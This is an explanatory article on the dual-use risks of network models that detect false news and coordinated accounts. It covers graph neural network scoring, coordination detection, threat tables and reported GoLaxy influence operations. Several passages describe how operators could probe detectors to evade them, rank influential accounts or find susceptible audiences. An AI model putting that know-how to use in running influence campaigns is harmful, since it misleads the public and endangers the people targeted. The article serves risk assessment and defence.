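# Dual-use risks of network models that detect fake news and coordinated accounts

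## How network-based detectors of false news and coordination work

Network-based detectors are statistical models that look for false news, or for groups of accounts acting together, by analysing who shares what and with whom. Each detector starts from a social graph, in which accounts and posts are points linked by follows, shares and replies. From this graph it computes scores, such as the probability that a post is false or that an account belongs to a coordinated campaign. Platforms and researchers want these scores mainly to find influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape public debate while hiding who is behind them. An operator, the person or organisation running such an effort, might want some of the same scores to help it avoid detection.

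As Proff (2020) explains in *Imagine we could detect fake news*, an article from a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, most text-based detectors learn from a large set of news items already labelled real or fake. They learn patterns in writing style, structure and choice of topic, but do no fact-checking and hold no information about, for example, who won an election. Adding records of who shared an item can improve detection.

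### Sharing trees, wider graphs and coordination networks

The simplest social graph is a tree showing how one news item spread. The item is the root, the accounts that shared it are the other points, and the links trace its path from sharer to sharer. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, distinguish models that use these trees from models that use a larger graph connecting many news items with their publishers, sharers and commenters. A tree model classifies each item separately, while a model using the larger graph can draw on evidence about one item to classify another that the same account shared.

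A sharing tree involves some guesswork. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (Dou, Shu and colleagues, 2021) built its trees from Twitter data and had to estimate who had passed an item to whom. If an account followed several earlier sharers, the paper drew the link from the most recent one, because Twitter showed the latest posts first. If the account followed none of the earlier sharers, it drew the link from the one with the most followers.

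*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is a recent example of the larger kind of graph. It covers thirty days on Moltbook, a social platform whose members are AI agents, and includes 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. Dated links show who posted, commented, replied and upvoted, and other links show which posts were visible in which feed each time the researchers looked. *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (2026) argues that much detection work ignores this wider record, even though an account's posting history and the accounts it interacts with are significantly useful for detection. The choice of graph also matters for misuse. Unlike a sharing tree, which records the history of one item, a wider graph describes accounts and remains informative about them after the item is forgotten.

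A coordination network links accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be likely by chance. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) point out that linked accounts may never have followed or replied to each other. This makes the network suitable for finding groups that hide their connection.

### How a graph neural network scores a post

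Most recent graph-based detectors of false news use a graph neural network, a model that judges each point in a graph partly from the points linked to it. The model takes a numerical description of each point as input. Dou and colleagues collected the latest 200 tweets from each account that had shared a news item, close to 20 million tweets in all. They used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, then averaged each account's lists into one that summarised what the account usually wrote about. They computed a list for the news item from its text in the same way.

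The network then works in rounds. In each round, every point combines its own list with the average of its neighbours' lists. William Hamilton's textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives the basic rule, which with averaging reads:

$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W_{\text{self}}\,h_u^{(k-1)} + W_{\text{neigh}}\,\frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{(k-1)} + b\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the description of point $u$ after round $k$, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. If $u$ is a post, its neighbours are the accounts that shared it. The weights $W_{\text{self}}$ and $W_{\text{neigh}}$ set how much the post's own description and its sharers' descriptions count, respectively. The constant $b$ shifts the result up or down, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that lets the model learn more than straight-line relations. A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

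Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a single number between 0 and 1 describes each point, and that a higher number means wording closer to that of known false news. A post has the value 0.4. Three accounts shared it, and their past posts give them the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. Let the weights be 0.5 for the post itself and 1 for its sharers, with $b = -0.3$. The new value of the post is

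$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.5.$$

A second post with the same wording also starts at 0.4, but its three sharers have the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.1, so the post's new value is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. The two posts' scores differ only because different accounts shared them. Real models do the same calculation, but with a list of several hundred numbers in place of each value and a table of numbers in place of each weight.

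In the second round, the sharers' values already include information from their own neighbours, so the post receives information from accounts two links away. After $k$ rounds, it has received information from points up to $k$ links away. In practice, few rounds are needed. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, obtained good results with two, and they reduced computation by randomly sampling a fixed number of neighbours at each step.

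After the last round, a detector like the one Dou and colleagues built averages the values of all points in the tree and appends the result to the description of the news text. A small classifier turns the combined list into two probabilities, one for fake and one for real. During training, the computer repeatedly compares these probabilities with the known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

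Training produces a rule for combining numbers that is not tied to the accounts used as examples. This was the main advance in the work of Hamilton and colleagues. Earlier methods computed a separate description for each point in one fixed graph, while their method learned a function that also handles points, and even entire graphs, not seen in training. Platforms need this because new accounts and posts arrive all the time. It also means that anyone who has the trained weights and can collect the same kind of data can score accounts that the original researchers never saw, although accuracy often falls when the campaign is new.

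### Building a coordination network

Research on coordination sped up after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Most methods since then assume that genuine users act independently and so resemble each other only a little, an assumption that *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) puts at the core of the field. These methods therefore treat unexpected similarity between users as a hint of coordination.

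*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) describes a general procedure for detecting coordinated accounts. The analyst first hypothesizes what a suspicious group would have in common and picks a trace that would reveal it, such as links, images, hashtags, reshared posts, times of activity or account names. The analyst then connects every account to the traces it left, for instance to every web link it shared. Finally, the analyst compares accounts pair by pair, joins similar ones, discards the weak ties and looks for clusters in what remains.

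One standard measure of similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items two accounts have in common by the number of different items they shared between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two accounts each shared 10 links and 8 were the same, they shared 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 different links between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Two other accounts that also shared 10 links each, but with only one in common, have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. Any threshold between these two values keeps the tie between the first pair and drops the tie between the second. A third account that closely resembles either member of the first pair forms a cluster with them.

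Counting every link equally can make unconnected accounts look coordinated, because thousands of unconnected people share the front page of a large newspaper. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) therefore uses a weighting, common in text search, that gives rare links more importance. In one common form, the weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 gets a weight of about 0.7, and a link shared by only two gets about 6.2. Two accounts that shared several of the same obscure pages then stand out far more than two that shared the same newspaper's front page.

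The threshold is the weak point of the procedure. Mannocci and colleagues find that researchers typically choose it "arbitrarily, without a strong underlying theoretical motivation", and that a value suited to one dataset cannot simply be reused for another. Strict filtering reduces false alarms but misses looser groups. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) avoids a single threshold by repeating the search for clusters at different levels of similarity. This lets it measure the degree of coordination, which other studies treat as simply present or absent.

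Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared account names, using them at different times. One cluster of six accounts had passed around seven names, some of which appeared to belong to opposing political camps. Further investigation showed that these accounts had staged fundraising campaigns to try to collect money from both sides. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) detects campaigns from estimates of whether a language model wrote each message. A single estimate reveals little about a campaign, so the method combines estimates across users, time windows and topics. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it revealed growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

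Fans and activists do not act independently, as these detectors assume ordinary users do. Supporters of a team or a cause repost the same announcements and use the same slogans at the same moment, often without any plan, and a coordination network will show this similarity. In June 2020 many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not mean to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. Accounts that hide their owners' identities are not necessarily harmful either. Some people in the Arab Spring, for example, hid their identities online to escape government surveillance. Mannocci and colleagues, who give this example, therefore separate finding groups that act alike from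 establishing whether each group is authentic, harmful or centrally organised. The second task still needs human analysts, and Pacheco and colleagues likewise recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster.

### Influence rankings, spread forecasts and exposed communities

A detector's graph can also be used to estimate other things, and some studies do this along the way. One such estimate is an influence ranking, which orders accounts by how far something they share is expected to spread. The simplest version counts how often others reshare an account's posts, and more refined versions factor in its position in the graph. Mannocci and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that compute such scores for coordinated groups, usually to see whether a few central accounts lead the rest. Attention tends to concentrate on a few accounts. On Moltbook, Mukherjee and colleagues found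 that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement, though these are software agents and the figure may not hold for people.

A sharing tree is of little use for detection until people have shared the item, and by then the damage may be under way. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) addresses this delay by using simulated agents to generate a virtual spread for the item in advance. This is close to a spread forecast, which predicts how many people will see or react to a post. The simulation is meant for earlier detection, but it is also useful to anyone else who wants to know how a post would travel.

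Other estimates concern audiences. *MoltGraph* counts the communities whose feeds included a post, which shows where amplified material ended up. Detectors that use sharers' past posts can also reveal what characterises communities that are vulnerable to false news. Proff describes the linguist Marco Del Tredici's finding that people who spread false news write about recurring topics in a recognisable style, in datasets on both politics and celebrities. She warns that models with access to user information can learn which political affiliation, religion, age or occupation is associated with sharing false news. Their mistakes then fall more heavily on some groups than on others, because they may classify a true story as false based on who shared it.

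### What the accuracy figures mean

Two proportions describe how well a detector finds its targets. Recall is the share of real targets that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines them into one score between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The false-positive rate measures the harm to everyone else. It is the share of genuine accounts or posts that the detector wrongly flags.

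These numbers depend on the mix of cases in the test. For example, a detector that finds 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones would have an F1 of 0.88 on a test set with 100 of each, where it would flag 80 campaign accounts and 2 genuine ones. On a platform sample with 100 campaign accounts and 9,900 genuine ones, the same detector would flag 80 campaign accounts and 198 genuine ones. Fewer than 30% of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would drop to 0.42. PolitiFact and GossipCop, the standard collections for false news, contain equal numbers of fake and real items in the form most studies use, so scores on them resemble the first case more than the second.

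On those collections, Dou and colleagues reached an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) of 84.6% for PolitiFact and 97.2% for GossipCop, compared with 76.5% and 85.8% for the best models that read only the news text. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested whether the graph explains such gains by giving the same descriptions of the points to a model that ignores the links. On GossipCop that model scored 90.8%, while five graph neural networks scored between 91.2% and 96.1%. The only network clearly ahead of it also received the text features separately from the graph. Accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90% when Karn and Jensen rewired the links at random, but two of the networks fell to the level of guessing when they shuffled the descriptions instead. The likely reason is that more than 75% of the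 points sit one step from the root, so there is hardly any structure to learn from. On artificial data with informative links and uninformative descriptions, the graph models easily outperformed the model that ignores links.

Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, seem to find the reverse. Their graph models beat a comparable model without links on all seven datasets, by roughly 12 to 30 points of F1. However, their graphs link articles with similar wording and contain no accounts. The margins also look less reliable on inspection. On one dataset, the graph model scored 96.8 with a spread of 0.2 across runs, while the comparison model scored 73.2 with a spread of 32, which suggests that some of the comparison runs failed.

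Karn and Jensen's result suggests that, on the best-known benchmarks, these detectors rely mostly on descriptions of posts and of the people who shared them, and rather little on the pattern of links. This matters for assessing misuse because a data release that removes the links but keeps the account histories may still expose most of the information the model relied on.

### What dual use means

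A dual-use tool can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Detectors are dual-use because their calculations do not depend on why someone wants the result. The three sharers in the example above average 0.6 whether a platform's safety team or an operator does the calculation. The same is true of coordination networks. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) drew a network of about 2,000 accounts and 7,000 links from discussion of the US election, using a method it describes as "entirely agnostic to the nature of the domains" that the accounts promoted. The researchers looked at the websites only after they had found the group. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, similarly describe language models as tools for both attackers and defenders.

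The same output can serve different purposes depending on who uses it. A platform can use an influence ranking to decide which accounts to check first during an election, while someone running coordinated accounts could use it to decide whose attention to seek. A health agency that learns which communities are most exposed to a vaccine rumour can send doctors there, but the rumour's author could use the same information to find an audience.

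## Listing who could misuse a detector and which outputs they would want

A team that wants to reduce a detector's risks needs a written threat assessment, because the term "dual-use" doesn't specify much about what could go wrong. The assessment lists the detector's outputs and records who could misuse each one, what access they would need and who would be harmed. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a set of checklists for research teams, includes instructions to write down specific harmful uses of their model and to name the person responsible for the documentation.

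Small research tools need such a list too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write mainly about the largest AI models, but they warn that focusing on those models' most advanced abilities can draw attention away from harms caused by smaller, specialised tools. They also recommend comparing any risk with a suitable base case. For a detector, that comparison gives the marginal risk, which a team can estimate only once it knows which misuses to compare.

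### Three kinds of misuse

Someone running an influence operation can use a detector to plan a campaign, for example by finding influential accounts or receptive audiences, and to learn what gets caught. The remaining kind of misuse is to turn the detector against genuine speakers, so that it flags true news or real activists. A government or political party could do this without running an influence operation.

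A detector can be used against genuine speakers even when its output is correct, because activists coordinate too. A government could use a coordination detector to find protest organisers and then call them inauthentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had only limited success in telling harmless coordination from harmful. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), which adapts coordination detection to video, warns that such tools could mislabel legitimate activism by accident or help someone suppress dissent on purpose. The survey *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) includes minority groups among the possible targets.

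Outsiders may also be able to cause false flags without having the detector. A post's score depends partly on which accounts shared it, so anyone who can influence which accounts share a true report can influence its score.

An assessment should separate these misuses from ordinary errors because the remedies differ. Higher accuracy protects people whom the detector would have flagged by mistake, but it does not protect the protest organisers in the example. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reproduces the ethics checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The checklist includes questions about harms from correct results, from incorrect results and from misuse.

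### What each output offers

A falsehood score helps a platform decide which posts to send to fact-checkers. An operator could use the same score to see which of its posts the detector rates as credible, and a politician could quote a high score to discredit a true report. The operator's use would harm readers, while the politician's would harm reporters and their sources. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami, in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* (2025), add that wrongly labelling legitimate news as fake can suppress minority or dissenting views. They imagine a platform with a detector that is more than 95% accurate and is repurposed in some regions to censor the opposition and protest-related posts. They also object to detectors that judge a story by the histories of the people who share it.

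A platform can use account scores to decide which accounts to investigate. *ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) trained a graph neural network to find "troll accounts", defined as accounts that take part in influence operations, on Reddit and X. Someone running such an operation could use the scores to check which of their accounts still pass as genuine. A government could present them as evidence against critics. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 genuine accounts, those 100 could include 45 of 9,000 mainstream accounts and 55 of 1,000 accounts in a protest movement, so the protesters would face eleven times the risk. To address this, *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussion on Telegram for testing detectors, reports false-positive rates separately for each political perspective.

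An influence ranking shows where a few interventions would matter most. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2026) ranked accounts in Italian vaccine discussions by how much misinformation they were likely to spread. Removing the top ten accounts would have eliminated 45.8% of the misinformation in a later period. If an operator used the same list to choose its targets, people near the top might be manipulated or harassed, and their followers might see more false news. Verdolotti and colleagues want human moderators to make the decisions, with audits and a right of appeal. These safeguards protect people from a platform's mistakes but wouldn't stop someone with a copy of the list from misusing it.

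Estimates of who is likely to believe misinformation carry the most direct risk to individuals. *Decoding Susceptibility* (Liu, Ma et al., 2023) estimates how readily Twitter users would believe COVID-19 misinformation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its model compares a user's recent posts with a false claim and learns from records of who reposted such claims. When human judges chose the more susceptible of two users, the model agreed with them 72.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak evidence about any one person, but an operator choosing an audience for false claims may only need the estimates to be right on average.

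The protective use is to warn people before they meet a false claim, called prebunking. In simulations, *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) found that warning the most susceptible people reduced the spread only slightly more than warning people at random. The same was true of methods that used only people's positions in the network. An operator who has only a list of receptive people might face a similar limit.

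Publishing group averages can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found a mean score of −2.82 for users in Republican-leaning US states and −3.66 for those in Democratic-leaning ones. The gap is less than one point on a 200-point scale, yet a map coloured by such scores could easily stigmatise whole states. In their ethics statement, they list stigma, privacy violations and targeted attacks as risks, and they require users of the trained model to sign an agreement prohibiting harmful use.

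*ALETHEIA* includes a related forecast of which ordinary users the trolls will interact with, so that platforms can warn those users. On average, the forecast ranked a real future interaction above a random pair of accounts 96.6% of the time, but random pairs are easy to rule out. A troll operator already knows whom it plans to contact, so it would probably learn more from a record of who replied.

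A spread forecast lets fact-checkers start with the rumours that will travel furthest, but an operator could use it to decide which message to keep promoting. *Predicting Viral Rumors and Vulnerable Users for Infodemic Surveillance* (Zhang and Gao, 2024) presents a model that predicts how many users will eventually spread a message. On the paper's Twitter data, its forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The model has to observe the early spread first, so an operator cannot use it to choose between messages that nobody has posted yet. The harm would fall on the people who see more of a successful falsehood.

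An explanation of a detector's verdict gives people a way to contest it. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026) describes a model that separates conspiracy theories from ordinary criticism in Telegram messages about COVID-19. The model represents the people, organisations and other entities in a message as a graph, then explains its verdict by finding the smallest part of the graph that still produces it. On average, it could drop about 75% of the entities. The paper warns that the detector could become a tool for censoring political opponents, and offers the explanations as a partial remedy because a moderator, an auditor or the message's author can inspect them. But an operator who receives the same explanation learns what led to the flag and can use it to evade the detector, which harms everyone who relies on it.

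### Levels of access

How far someone can take these misuses depends on what they can obtain. The table lists five levels of access.

| Access | Misuse it permits |
|---|---|
| The paper only | Skilled actors can rebuild the method. Others learn its general findings and whatever the paper reveals about particular accounts or communities. |
| Occasional queries | An operator can look up a few accounts. Anyone can quote a single high score against a true report or a real activist. |
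| Unlimited queries | An operator can rank large numbers of accounts and learn in detail what the detector catches. |
| Full code and model | An operator can do all this in private, with no query limits or logs. A censor can retrain the model to flag something else. Both still need social data. |
| The underlying data | Anyone with basic skills can search for influential accounts and receptive audiences, even without the model. |

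The levels are not a simple scale from safe to dangerous, because a graph neural network needs a social graph to score, but the data are revealing even without the model. Zhang and Gao, for example, define a user's true vulnerability as the share of rumours among all the stories the user helped to spread. Someone who helped to spread ten stories, six of them rumours, has a vulnerability of 0.6. Zhang and Gao's model estimates this number for people whose history it lacks, but anyone who holds the labelled history can calculate it by counting.

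### Which actors lack the means

State bodies can usually hire the engineers to build a detector, and some can order platforms to hand over data. Firms for hire, such as the Chinese company GoLaxy, which has been accused of involvement in influence operations, may have the engineers but need to buy or collect the data. Amateurs generally lack both the engineers and the data.

Computing power is a minor obstacle, since Saeed and colleagues trained their forecasting model in hours on ordinary processors. Labels are harder to get, and their work depended on lists of troll accounts that Reddit and Twitter had released. Writing the posts is no longer much of an obstacle. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) finds that small, openly available models can already keep up a political persona convincingly. An amateur with such a model still does not know which accounts matter or who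 might listen, so a finished ranking would help amateurs more than a state with its own analysts.

Even the best-equipped operator would want to query a platform's private detector to learn what it catches. A state body can build a good detector of its own, but it cannot reproduce the platform's exact verdicts. A university prototype reveals much less about what platforms catch, unless a platform adopts it or uses something similar.

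### A framework for attack and defence

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, provide a more general way to think about who gains from an AI system. They list six elements, each with two parts:

- raw capability: how many tasks the system can do, and how well it does them
- accessibility and control: who can use it, and how complex their interactions with it can be
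- adaptability: how easily people can modify it, and how easily its knowledge transfers to other models
- release: how tightly the developer controls distribution, and how easily others can build the system into their products
- safeguards: technical limits, and monitoring and auditing
- context: geopolitical stability, and the strength of regulation

They illustrate the framework with AI models that produce and detect disinformation, though most of the details concern models that produce it. Several of their points also apply to network detectors. They argue that a system which accepts detailed instructions is more useful to both legitimate users and misusers than one which allows only simple requests. Similarly, a detector that returns an exact score reveals more than one that answers yes or no, and an explanation reveals even more. An assessment should therefore record how much information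 each output reveals and who can query the detector. Adaptability also helps both groups, since a platform can retrain its detector when a new campaign appears and a censor can retrain the same model on posts that criticise the government.

Other parts of the example fit badly. A language model can refuse to write propaganda, but a detector cannot recognise a harmful request, because a safety team and an operator would both send the same request to score an account. Its safeguards therefore have to restrict who can query it, how often, and what it returns. The framework also has no separate place for data. A small language model can write false stories on a phone, but a network detector needs a recent record of who shared what, so control over that record may matter more than control over the model.

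Corsi and colleagues expect strong regulation to reduce misuse. That is plausible for firms and amateurs, but a government that wants to silence activists could use its regulatory power to make a platform run the detector against them. The assessment of this kind of misuse should cover whether courts and independent regulators can restrain the government.

The framework also does not determine which side gains more. Corsi and colleagues leave measuring each element to future research. For now, the framework works best as a list of questions, plus one about data.

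### A university team's assessment

Suppose a university team has trained a graph neural network on a year of posts about health in one country. It scores posts for falsehood and ranks accounts by expected influence, using the text of each account's past posts. This is a realistic project. Proff describes how Shantanu Chandra, a master's student in Amsterdam, built a graph neural network that used what sharers had posted before and how they were connected. Zhang and Gao went further and combined a rumour label, a spread forecast and a vulnerability score in one model, with public code and data. In discussing implications, they consider only protective uses, such as alerting vulnerable users.

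The team's assessment might contain these entries:

| Output | Possible misuse | Who could do it, and with what access | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ranking | Planning: an operator chooses whose attention to seek for a vaccine rumour | An amateur or a firm without its own data, given the ranked list or unlimited queries | The people on the list and their followers |
| Post score | Learning what gets caught: an operator finds out which of its posts look credible | Any operator with unlimited queries or the model, mainly if a platform uses a similar detector | Patients and others who rely on health news |
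| Post score | Turning the detector on genuine speakers: an official quotes a high score to dismiss a true report of a hospital failure | Anyone who can make a single query | Reporters, whistleblowers and patients |
| Account ranking | Turning the detector on genuine speakers: a ministry uses the list to find prominent critics of its health policy | A state body with the ranked list, or with the model and its own data | Doctors, patient groups and activists |
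| Past posts used in training | Planning: an operator searches for people who often share health rumours | Anyone with the data and basic skills | The people whose posts the team collected |

Limiting the number of queries would hinder an operator who wants to learn what the detector catches, but not the official, who needs only one query. For the official's case, the team would do better to measure how often the detector wrongly flags true reports that criticize the authorities. The account ranking appears twice in the table because an operator and a ministry would want it for different reasons, and the ministry may not need the team's data. Deciding what to publish comes later and also depends on how much these outputs add to existing tools.

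### Why a disavowal is not enough

Unlike the table, a sentence such as "This model is intended for research, and we do not condone its misuse" could apply to any model. It doesn't name an output, an actor or a harm, so a reviewer has nothing to check and the team has nothing to change.

*RADAR* (2026) trains a fake-news detector against a generator of false stories, and its ethics statement acknowledges that others could repurpose the generator to write more deceptive stories. The statement describes the system as strictly defensive and does not advocate using the generator to create content, but this wording would not stop anyone from misusing it. The statement also encourages rate limits, logging and human review, which could reduce misuse if someone put them in place.

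Such gaps are common in at least one neighbouring field. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 57% recognised the potential for dual use, but only 15% reported concrete countermeasures and 7% documented how they had weighed harms against benefits and reached a decision. Checklists do not necessarily close the gap, since researchers can complete them with one-word answers. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) answers "No" to whether the researchers discussed potential misuse and "Yes" to whether they described steps to prevent or mitigate negative outcomes.

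*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can influence the sources that AI search tools cite, names the findings that a manipulator could reuse, including the identification of high-value targets. It says that the researchers will withhold their templates for generating content. It argues that the measurements will probably help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy the practical knowledge from companies that sell related services. The study does not measure that difference, but a reviewer can at least test the argument by checking whether those services identify the same targets.

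## Checking the concern against what influence operators have done

The university team's assessment describes what someone could do with a detector. To judge how seriously to take each entry, the team also needs to know what operators have done so far. The evidence includes sales brochures, leaked company files, accounts that platforms have traced and interviews with researchers. These sources deserve different weights. For example, a brochure advertising a tool that maps a country's opinion leaders may describe a working system or only a plan.

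### Four levels of evidence

One way to grade the evidence is by how far it follows a capability from promise to result.

| Level | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A capability claimed | A brochure, a company website, an operator's report to a superior | Whether the tool exists |
| A tool built | Working software, screenshots, files of collected data | Whether anyone used it on an audience |
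| A tool used | Accounts, posts or servers that outsiders traced to the operator | Whether it changed what anyone believed or did |
| An effect measured | A comparison between people who met the campaign and similar people who did not | Whether a particular tool caused the effect |

The grade should apply to a specific capability, because one company can earn several grades. A firm may have run fake accounts on a real platform but only advertised its network analysis, and finding the accounts does not confirm that the analysis exists. A boast about results is also still a claim, even if it includes precise numbers. Firms have reason to exaggerate to attract customers, and employees have reason to exaggerate to please their superiors.

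Measuring a planted article's effect on belief requires comparing its readers with similar people who never saw it. If 30% of readers believe the article's main claim and 28% of the comparison group do too, the article's effect is about 2 percentage points. Measuring how much a network tool contributed to that effect would require another comparison, between a campaign planned with the tool and a similar one planned without it.

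### GoLaxy

GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose Chinese name is Zhongke Tianji, began by monitoring public opinion and later worked on ways to manipulate it. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, traces the company to the Software Research Laboratory of the Institute of Computing Technology, which is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's state research body. The laboratory dates from 1998. GoLaxy's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director and heads a laboratory for network data science. The company appears to sell the work of researchers there who call themselves the Tianji Team.

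By 2009 GoLaxy was marketing a Public Opinion Monitoring System to government and corporate clients. Its advertising cited the 2008 Sanlu scandal as an example, in which contaminated milk powder made many infants ill. Early warning of such a scandal could help a health ministry protect children, but it could also help officials contain the news. Ohlberg reads the advertising as a promise to detect politically sensitive incidents and keep them under control.

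In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist who works at Vanderbilt University, received a link to files in Chinese that appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. He examined them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. Benson was "very skeptical" at first, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The New York Times first reported the story that August, and Vanderbilt has since published the files as an archive. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents the archive as evidence for policymakers, journalists and the public to examine for themselves.

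The 399 pages describe a system for watching politicians in Taiwan, following public sentiment during elections there and running coordinated campaigns to divide Taiwanese society, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other US political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy also appeared to be tracking thousands of right-wing influencers. According to The Record, the method is to collect millions of data points from social platforms, build psychological profiles from them and use a language model to run fake personas suited to each target.

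The claim that comes closest to describing a network detector is in an SC Media news brief, which cites Goldstein as saying that GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" creates fake profiles, maps networks and pushes messages favourable to Beijing. The brief does not specify how the system maps networks, which could be as simple as counting who reshares whom. GoLaxy also did not need an influence ranking to select members of Congress, since their names are public. A ranking would be more useful for choosing among thousands of lesser-known influencers.

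GoLaxy denied the allegections when The New York Times asked for comment. Around the same time, Goldstein and Benson saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions are consistent with the leaked files but do not confirm them, because a company facing a scandal might remove such pages anyway. Ohlberg's research is better support because part of it does not depend on the leak. Using company websites, procurement records and press reports, she found that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. What it did for them is less certain. Benson and Goldstein (2026) say only, in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, that the firm "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

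Accounts differ on how extensively GoLaxy had used its personas. The Record reports that, according to the documents, they were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan and possibly in the United States. Firstpost similarly says the company has carried out influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In a New York Times essay quoted in press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated".

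Ohlberg's description from April 2026 is more modest. She reports that researchers found the fake accounts in the company's files to be at an early stage of development, and that they did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The documents also suggest that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Both descriptions could be true, since the accounts could have been active but crude. But Ohlberg's is the safer basis for an assessment, because the stronger description relies on the company's own papers, in which employees may have presented plans as achievements.

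On this evidence, GoLaxy had built the profiles, since the files contain names, photographs and screenshots. It had also built fake accounts, and there is some evidence that it used them. The network mapping is a claimed capability. Nobody has measured an effect on opinion in Taiwan, Hong Kong or the United States, so the essay's phrase about reshaping public opinion overstates the evidence.

### An industry that sells monitoring and manipulation together

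Ohlberg argues that GoLaxy is typical of a large Chinese industry that sells services for monitoring and manipulating public opinion. The Communist Party treats public anger as a threat to its rule, and officials' careers can suffer when criticism escalates. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbreaks of public anger. Police departments, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began buying monitoring services, and many competing firms emerged to supply them.

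The basic product follows posts across platforms in real time and sends an alert when criticism starts to spread. Many suppliers also sell ways to respond. On Chinese platforms, the usual responses are to censor the discussion or flood it with posts from organised commenters. One Beijing firm, Zhongke Dianji, includes a system for managing such commenters, called "Army Dog", in its range of public-opinion products, so a customer can find criticism and try to bury it with tools from the same company.

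This evidence of use supports the concern that governments will use detection against genuine speakers. It is weaker evidence about network detectors, because noticing that a topic is spreading is simpler than scoring accounts in a social graph. The size of the market therefore does not show that these customers want or use graph neural networks. Ohlberg also does not measure how much organised comments change people's minds.

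The industry still works mainly inside China, but customers increasingly ask for coverage of Western platforms. Even authorities in small cities with few international ties want it, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use those platforms and criticism can start there. Some also want to control thousands of fake accounts. Other firms seek more powerful clients. Beijing TRS Information Technology, which specialises in predicting election results, names the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, as a customer. It is unclear what the ministry bought, because intelligence and military bodies do not usually publish purchase details.

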